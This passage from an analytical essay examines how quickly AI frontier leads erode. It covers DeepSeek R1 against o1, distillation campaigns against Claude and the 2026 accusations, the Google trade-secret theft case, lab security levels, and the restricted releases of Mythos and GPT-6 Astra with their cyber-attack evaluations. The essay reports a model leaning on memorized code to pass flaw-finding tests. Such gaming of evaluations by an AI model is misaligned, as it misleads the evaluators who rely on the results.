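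This figure is much too low as the price of building a model like R1. It leaves out the training of V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the method depended on. It also leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, failed approaches, salaries and chip purchases. But for a company that already has a strong base model and knows what to do, $294,000 is a reasonable guide to the computing cost of adding reasoning.

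Another objection is that R1 may owe some of its ability to OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. The researchers say they did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs, but that denial covers only the final phase of V3-Base's training, and outsiders cannot verify it.

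There is better evidence that the method doesn't need o1's reasoning. V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, also before o1. This raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason without any text from o1, but it can't show what went into R1.

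A further experiment suggests how much OpenAI was protecting by hiding the reasoning. DeepSeek took a model with 32 billion weights and improved it in two ways. Reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning it on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, most of them with full reasoning, brought it to 72.6% with far less computing power. A small developer that could read a strong model's reasoning would thus have done better by copying it than by repeating the original training. OpenAI denied its rivals that shortcut, and DeepSeek then gave it to everyone by publishing R1's weights, which write out their reasoning in full. (In 2026 American developers accused Chinese ones of distilling closed models on a large scale.)

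### Why the second secret was shorter-lived

GPT-4's one-year lead and o1's four-month lead aren't quite comparable. GPT-4's lead ended when a rival passed its overall score, whereas R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming but remained behind elsewhere. On the other hand, the four months are counted from the release of o1's preview. R1 matched the stronger December version only about five weeks after its release.

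The main difference was what rivals lacked. In 2023 they knew the general method behind GPT-4 but had not yet done a training run of that size. By late 2024 several companies had base models better than GPT-4, but to match o1 they needed a method. Once they had it, using it took little additional computing.

The method was also valuable. DeepSeek built R1 and its ordinary chat model, V3, on the same base, but R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro and V3 scored 75.9%. According to the equation Mertens and colleagues fitted to 809 models, V3 would have needed four to five times as much training compute to gain those 8 points. The improvement in mathematics was much larger, from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME 2024. Part of the gain, however, comes from the extra computing R1 uses to answer each question.

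DeepSeek finished its reasoning model a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1. In Mansfield's study of new products, imitators needed on average 70% as long as the original developers. If DeepSeek started on the day of the announcement and worked at that pace, o1 would have taken OpenAI only about six months. Either reasoning models are unusually easy to imitate, or DeepSeek had a head start.

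DeepSeek did have a head start. Its researchers had published GRPO early in 2024, months before o1. They may also have seen the method work before o1 launched. The paper can be read as saying that they ran the Qwen2-Math experiment before that launch, although the sentence may mean only that Alibaba's model is older than o1. Much of what they built on was public. OpenAI itself had published PPO in 2017, and by 2022 other researchers had trained models on successful chains of thought that the models had generated themselves.

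But public research suggested several approaches. DeepSeek also tried grading each step of the reasoning and using a search method like the one behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but gave up on both for large-scale training. OpenAI's announcement named reinforcement learning and a long chain of thought, so a research director knew where to put people and chips. They couldn't learn from it that the simplest version, rewarding only the final answer, would work.

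The method was simple only for developers with a strong base model. Guo and colleagues report that their early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights did not meaningfully improve results on AIME, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. (The Alibaba model that did improve was specialised for mathematics.) Weak models also struggle because a model that never solves a problem gets no signal from it, as the formula for *A* shows. So the secret of o1 was short-lived among the few companies with large base models. Other developers would have needed much longer to work it out themselves, but DeepSeek published its weights and its method.

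### Seven weeks at the top

Bogaart and colleagues put the longest lead on the index, GPT-4's, at roughly a year, and the second longest, o1's, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and early summer 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

These are changes of model, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. The scores in Epoch AI's table from spring 2026 give roughly this sequence:

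| Model | Developer | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |

GPT-5.5 Pro then took the lead from GPT-5.4 Pro on 23 April. The lead changed six times in these 259 days, but OpenAI held it for 222 of them. Some of the changes may not be real, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro each took the lead by less than one point, and the uncertainty in the scores is several times larger than that.

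A developer can also lose first place quickly while most of its competitors remain far behind. Google could end OpenAI's lead by scoring a fraction of a point higher, even if every other developer were still months behind. Epoch AI found that no Chinese model had ever led the index, so o1 lost first place to an American model even though R1 had matched it on several tests.

The index also measures a lead from the date a model is released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release the full model until 16 April 2025. When DeepSeek caught up with o1 in January 2025, OpenAI had therefore already shown the public a stronger model that outsiders couldn't yet buy. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld some of their strongest models from the public, and an index based on public releases omits those models for as long as the restriction lasts.

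## Copying the leader: distillation in 2026 and the theft of Google's designs

OpenAI made distillation harder by hiding o1's reasoning, because rivals couldn't train their models on it. In 2026 American developers and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, and some American officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese models are only months behind.

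### What a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a large network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits, and it misread 67 of 10,000 test images. A smaller network trained on the same training data misread 146. When they also trained the smaller network, the student, to match the teacher's outputs, it misread 74.

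The outputs helped because they include a probability for every digit, not just the right answer. If the teacher gives an image of a 2 a small probability of being a 3 and almost none of being a 4, the student can learn that this particular 2 looks somewhat like a 3. In one experiment the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

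If *q*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer *i* and *p*ᵢ is the student's, training tries to minimise

loss = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The loss is smallest when every *p*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ, so a perfect student would copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Distillation therefore tends to leave the student at or below the teacher's level.

In a language model, the "answers" are the possible next pieces of text. A company selling access to its model usually shows only the text, not the probabilities, so a rival learns less from each example. Seeing the model's reasoning makes up for some of the missing information. The answer to a problem in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, or about 10 bits of information, while the reasoning also includes every step that led to it. In DeepSeek's experiment with a smaller model, training on R1's reasoning worked far better than trial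 and error, but the model still fell short of R1.

A student can sometimes overtake its teacher if its developer checks the teacher's answers. If the teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, four independent attempts have a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) of including at least one correct solution. A student that trains only on the correct solutions may become more reliable than the teacher. A developer can also train the student by reinforcement learning, using the teacher to write practice problems or mark the student's attempts. The student then isn't imitating the teacher's answers, so the teacher's ability no longer sets a firm limit on the student's.

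Copying another model saves the most attempts over trial and error when success is rare. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts, on average, to produce one correct solution to learn from, while the model it copies needs only two if it succeeds half the time.

The prices suggest that copying a model saves more on research than on computing. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites a price of $50 per million tokens of output for Anthropic's Claude Fable. At that price, 800,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000, not much less than the $294,000 DeepSeek reported for training R1. But the copier doesn't have to know how its rival trained the teacher model, or pay for the experiments that failed.

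Copying also has limits. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models improved little or not at all on tests of skills that the copied data didn't cover. They had learned ChatGPT's style without most of its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding copied data, so a developer still needs the chips to train a good base model.

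### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. That month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, but didn't name a company behind it.

The most detailed accusation came on 23 February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

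Anthropic published much larger numbers on 10 September, in a report that named seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these counts for four of them. The last column assumes that each campaign ran for the whole stated period.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
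| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba conducted almost 3 million exchanges a day, enough to match the total from Anthropic's February statement in less than a week.

These are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the accounts. The counts are also a poor measure of how much the rivals learned. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed them its answers, so some of the traffic served customers, whether or not the companies also trained on it. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. But a developer may not need millions of answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao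 Tong University that used about 5,000 answers from o1 to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

Two days before Anthropic's report, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and claimed that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

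The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. But a customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers without knowing why.

Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Beijing rejected the agencies' claims as "unfounded accusations" and said that many AI companies use distillation. In private, at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters. Chinese developers have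 since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but those terms give them little power over a company in China. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, would be "on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation that amounts to theft. The sanctions the United States imposed in October were for a different offence, the theft of documents from Google.

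### How much of the catch-up is copying?

An American official told Reuters that US officials believe large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) is closer to the second view. He accepts that distillation helps Chinese developers get their models to reason, but he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also considers Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating AI agents its own achievement. He thinks ending the distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He still wants sanctions for the fraud that some developers used to gain access, but not for distillation itself, which American companies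 use too.

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of these came out after R1's release in January 2025, including GPT-5, which came out that August. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3. But the list doesn't include o1, the model that R1 matched, so it does little to show that DeepSeek developed a reasoning model by copying.

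The agencies make a more specific allegation against Moonshot, that it took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to tune a model but hardly enough to train one of K3's size from scratch. Answers copied from Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3's behaviour in the final stages of training, but most of its general ability must have come from earlier work, which may have included copying from older models.

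In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes similarly to Fable. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the web is full of text by American models, as DeepSeek found in its own training data. A model could learn from that text to call itself Claude, even if its developer never queried Claude.

Chinese companies' published methods don't settle the question either, because a paper can show that a method works but not that the company used nothing else. Some papers describe copying openly. In April 2025 Alibaba's researchers explained how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in various languages for smaller Qwen models.

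The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If the think tank IFP is right that distillation roughly halves the lag that computing power alone would predict, ending distillation would roughly double China's lag. That would make copying the main reason the lag is short, as American officials believe. But even without distillation, China would be only about a year behind, as Fedasiuk's argument implies.

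The best evidence would come from a Chinese company training the same base model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, and comparing the results. No outsider can do this with Kimi K3, because Moonshot published the weights but not all of the training data.

In late 2026, American companies made distillation harder and the US government restricted rented chips. Outsiders may learn something from the effects, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA should differ by stage of training. Losing access to American models' answers should slow post-training, which refines a model's skills and produces the smaller releases, while losing chips should delay the large pretraining runs behind the flagship models.

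The first case only partly fits this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but delayed it partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. Yet in the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a smaller model, which is the kind of release that Chan expected to suffer first. Perhaps Z.ai had already collected what it needed for GLM-5.4, or perhaps the anonymous source overstated the safeguards' effect.

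Comparing companies would be more informative. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on Nvidia chips rented abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems using its chips. If only Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind, the cause is more likely to be chips than distillation, and the reverse is true if all four slow down by about the same amount. Timing may also help, because some data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. A slowdown before that date would be harder to blame on the chip rule, although companies may already have changed their plans because of it.

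### The Google engineer who took the designs

A rival can use distillation to copy what a model does, but it needs documents or people to copy the machines and software that trained the model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, supplied both.

Between May 2022 and May 2023 Ding uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a second, and they presented over 2,000 pages at trial. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files described Google's own AI chips, the systems built around them and around ordinary graphics chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The case was about how Google builds and runs its training machines, and Ding wasn't accused of taking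 a model's weights.

While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform of ten thousand chips: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China, Ding had an intern use his badge at Google's office so that he seemed to be there.

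Prosecutors charged Ding in 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven convictions for lack of evidence. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

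On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

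On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates. It used the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which allows sanctions on foreigners who have engaged in significant theft of American trade secrets. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

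The theft probably didn't reduce Google's lead by much. Zhisuan was a small start-up, and a description of a supercomputer is of limited use to a company that can't buy thousands of chips. But the case also shows how little the law can do to protect a lead. A court can punish a thief and perhaps deter others, but it can't undo what a competitor has already learned. The law is also slow compared with how often the lead changes. More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence, while the median model on the Epoch index stays in first place for about seven weeks.

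### Staff who change employers

Most knowledge leaves a laboratory legally. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Confidentiality agreements still forbid taking files and revealing secrets, but the researcher will most likely remember which experiments failed.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, measured some of this movement in its *State of Talent Report* for 2025. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic kept about 80% of its staff over two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

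At these rates, a secret is hard to keep even within a small team. Suppose ten people at a company know a training method, and each has a 67% chance of staying for two years. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 86%. At Anthropic's retention rate, that chance is still 67%. Not everyone who leaves joins a competitor or reveals anything, and companies try hardest to keep the people who know the most. But the ten IBM developers who kept differential cryptanalysis secret for well over a decade worked in a calmer labour market.

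Meta may have gained the most from hiring. In the summer of 2025 it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with some pay packages reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars or more. It made Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4, chief scientist of its new laboratory. By November 2026 Meta had risen from last to second among eight well-known companies in the Arena's ranking. Meta also spent enormous sums on chips in those years, so hiring can't explain all of the rise.

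Companies have gone to court to try to stop employees from taking secrets to rivals. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees to obtain secrets about its Grok models and data centres. xAI had already sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, who denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did, but not any misconduct by OpenAI itself. The need to show misconduct by the new employer makes such suits difficult to win, because a company can benefit from what a new employee knows without asking for a document.

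Developers can also pay departing researchers not to join a competitor for a time. Google DeepMind has reportedly done this in Britain, where such agreements can be enforceable, keeping some researchers on full pay for up to a year. Within a year, most of what they know about the newest models goes out of date.

### What strong secrecy costs

Better security could stop some of these losses. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels, each of which should stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

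| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
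| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Ding was an insider with little money or organisation, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop someone like him. For the higher levels, RAND recommends that developers work towards completely isolated networks for training and research, and limit how much data can physically leave the systems that hold the weights.

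A limit on outgoing data protects weights well because they are large. If each weight takes one byte, a model the size of GLM-5.5 fills about 3 terabytes. Copying it through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes per second would take almost a year. But a ten-page description of how to train the model might take up 50 kilobytes and would leave in half a second. To protect its training methods, a company also has to restrict what its researchers tell each other.

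Secrecy between teams slows research, because researchers learn from one another's results and a team that doesn't know what another has tried will repeat its mistakes. OpenAI had some of this trouble while developing o1, then code-named Strawberry. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that staff had to check whether colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Robert Oppenheimer let scientists at Los Alamos talk fairly freely, which helped them finish the bomb sooner but also helped Klaus Fuchs learn how it worked.

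Nobody outside the companies knows how much strict isolation would slow AI research, but even a small slowdown matters when leads are short. If isolation slows a company's research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. A seven-week lead would be gone in about 16 months if rivals kept their normal pace. Isolation is worth it only if leaks would otherwise help rivals by more than 1.2 months a year.

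A company that isolates its researchers when its competitors don't therefore risks falling behind them. If the US government imposed strict security on every American laboratory, none of them would lose ground to the others, but all of them would lose some to China unless the leaks they stopped would have helped China more than the security slowed them down.

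## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: withholding the model itself

A developer can also protect its work by limiting who can use the finished model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but didn't offer it to the public. It published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest hacking abilities to approved users. Both companies publicly described what their models could do, so their rivals had that information too.

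### Who received Mythos, and why

Anthropic gave access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The organisations were to use Mythos to find weaknesses in that software before attackers did. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

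An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an *exploit*, which takes advantage of that weakness. Mythos could do both. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biggest worry from its own tests was that the model could also assemble complete attacks. This was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and agreed that Mythos was a major advance in building exploits.

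Anthropic expected many other models to gain the same ability before long, and wanted defenders to have a head start, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Google, which competes with Anthropic for first place, was a launch partner, so it could use the model even though the public couldn't.

### The 32-step test

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got early access to Mythos. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

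In May, AISI published results for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes a July result for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Model | Attempts finished, out of 10 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |

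OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Two weeks is far too short to train such a model, so OpenAI must have developed most of this ability before it heard about Mythos. It didn't need to query Mythos or copy its answers, and Anthropic couldn't have stopped OpenAI from developing the ability by keeping Mythos even more secret.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had fully caught up. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished six of its ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished three. But if two equally good models finished nine of 20 attempts between them, Mythos would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by luck. Mythos was also the only one to finish AISI's second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The two were almost level on AISI's six longest single tasks, each estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is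 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

The simulated networks are easier targets than real ones because nobody defends them and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but that the test can't show how it would do against well-defended ones.

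By August, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the government and worked with AISI on the Kimi K3 evaluation. The most capable models finished it in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do.

### Fable 5: three days on sale

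On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to give the public a Mythos-level model without its most dangerous uses. Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their help in risky areas, mainly hacking and biology. Vetted organisations could get Claude Mythos 5, released at the same time.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic called the order an "export control directive" issued under "national security authorities" and said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

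*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls on AI chips, used national security export controls to order Anthropic not to distribute the models to foreigners. Under American export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in how the United States uses these controls, and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

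Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. After negotiations, it first restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations. According to Willison, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. Customers had been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

During those weeks Anthropic still had its best models but couldn't sell them, so its customers didn't benefit from its lead. Meanwhile, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports, people in Silicon Valley were praising Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 for matching models like Claude Opus 4.8 at long, independent tasks. Opus 4.8 was an older Anthropic model that the order didn't affect.

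### Astra: withholding some of the functions

On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety rules, the level included models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra anyway. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only approved users can get the full capabilities.

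By autumn the two companies were therefore doing much the same thing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, the restricted Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6%, so the safeguards barely reduced performance for ordinary users on those tasks.

This kind of release also leaves most of the model open to copying. A rival can query the public version about mathematics or programming as much as it likes, and is refused answers only in the restricted fields. US agencies accuse Moonshot of copying Fable 5, which was such a public version. The original Mythos Preview was much better protected, because only a few known organisations could query it.

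The restrictions also make it harder to tell who is ahead. On CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%. But the two companies' models faced different tasks, so the 15-point gap may come from the tasks rather than the models. Most outside researchers can't check, because they can't use either model.

### Had a Chinese model caught up with Mythos?

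Claims that Chinese models had matched Mythos began in June 2026, two months after the announcement. The security company 360 said its Tulongfeng system had reached the same level, but Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified this. Headlines also said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes the independent test in circulation, which the security company Semgrep ran on one type of flaw. GLM-5.2 did well, scoring about 39% against 32 to 37% for Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available programming tool, but the test didn't compare it with Mythos.

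Its successor, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. Z.ai reported the figures in the first three rows below, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The last row comes from Anthropic's tests, which Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

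| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos | Version of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | Mythos 5 |
| ExploitBench (overall score) | 54.4% | 78.0% | Mythos 5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 | Mythos 5 |
| ExploitBench (complete exploits) | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 | Mythos Preview |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this test, GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it in April, or nearly five months after if the count runs to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

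It still fell far short of June's Mythos 5 at building exploits. The best models had improved a lot in the meantime. In July CAISI found that they achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, or about half, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, though Anthropic and CAISI may have run the test differently.

Broader measures disagree about whether GLM-5.3 had reached even the April model. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-April, just after Mythos Preview appeared. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, which was in January or February,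 before Mythos. (AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for earlier open-weight models.)

The security company Irregular found a larger gap on multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a test with different scenarios. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

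When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, the model drew on code it had memorized during training in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so tests based on public software can overstate how well any model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

A test with newly written programs avoids this problem. In November the Israeli company A Security had seven models attack websites it had built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating all five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Mythos wasn't in the test, and each model worked inside A Security's own system of four cooperating agents, which could have made up for some of a weaker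 model's shortcomings.

### How much time defenders gained

The stated purpose of withholding Mythos was to give defenders time, and there is some evidence that it did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. But this figure doesn't show how many of the flaws were repaired, and a repair protects only those who install it.

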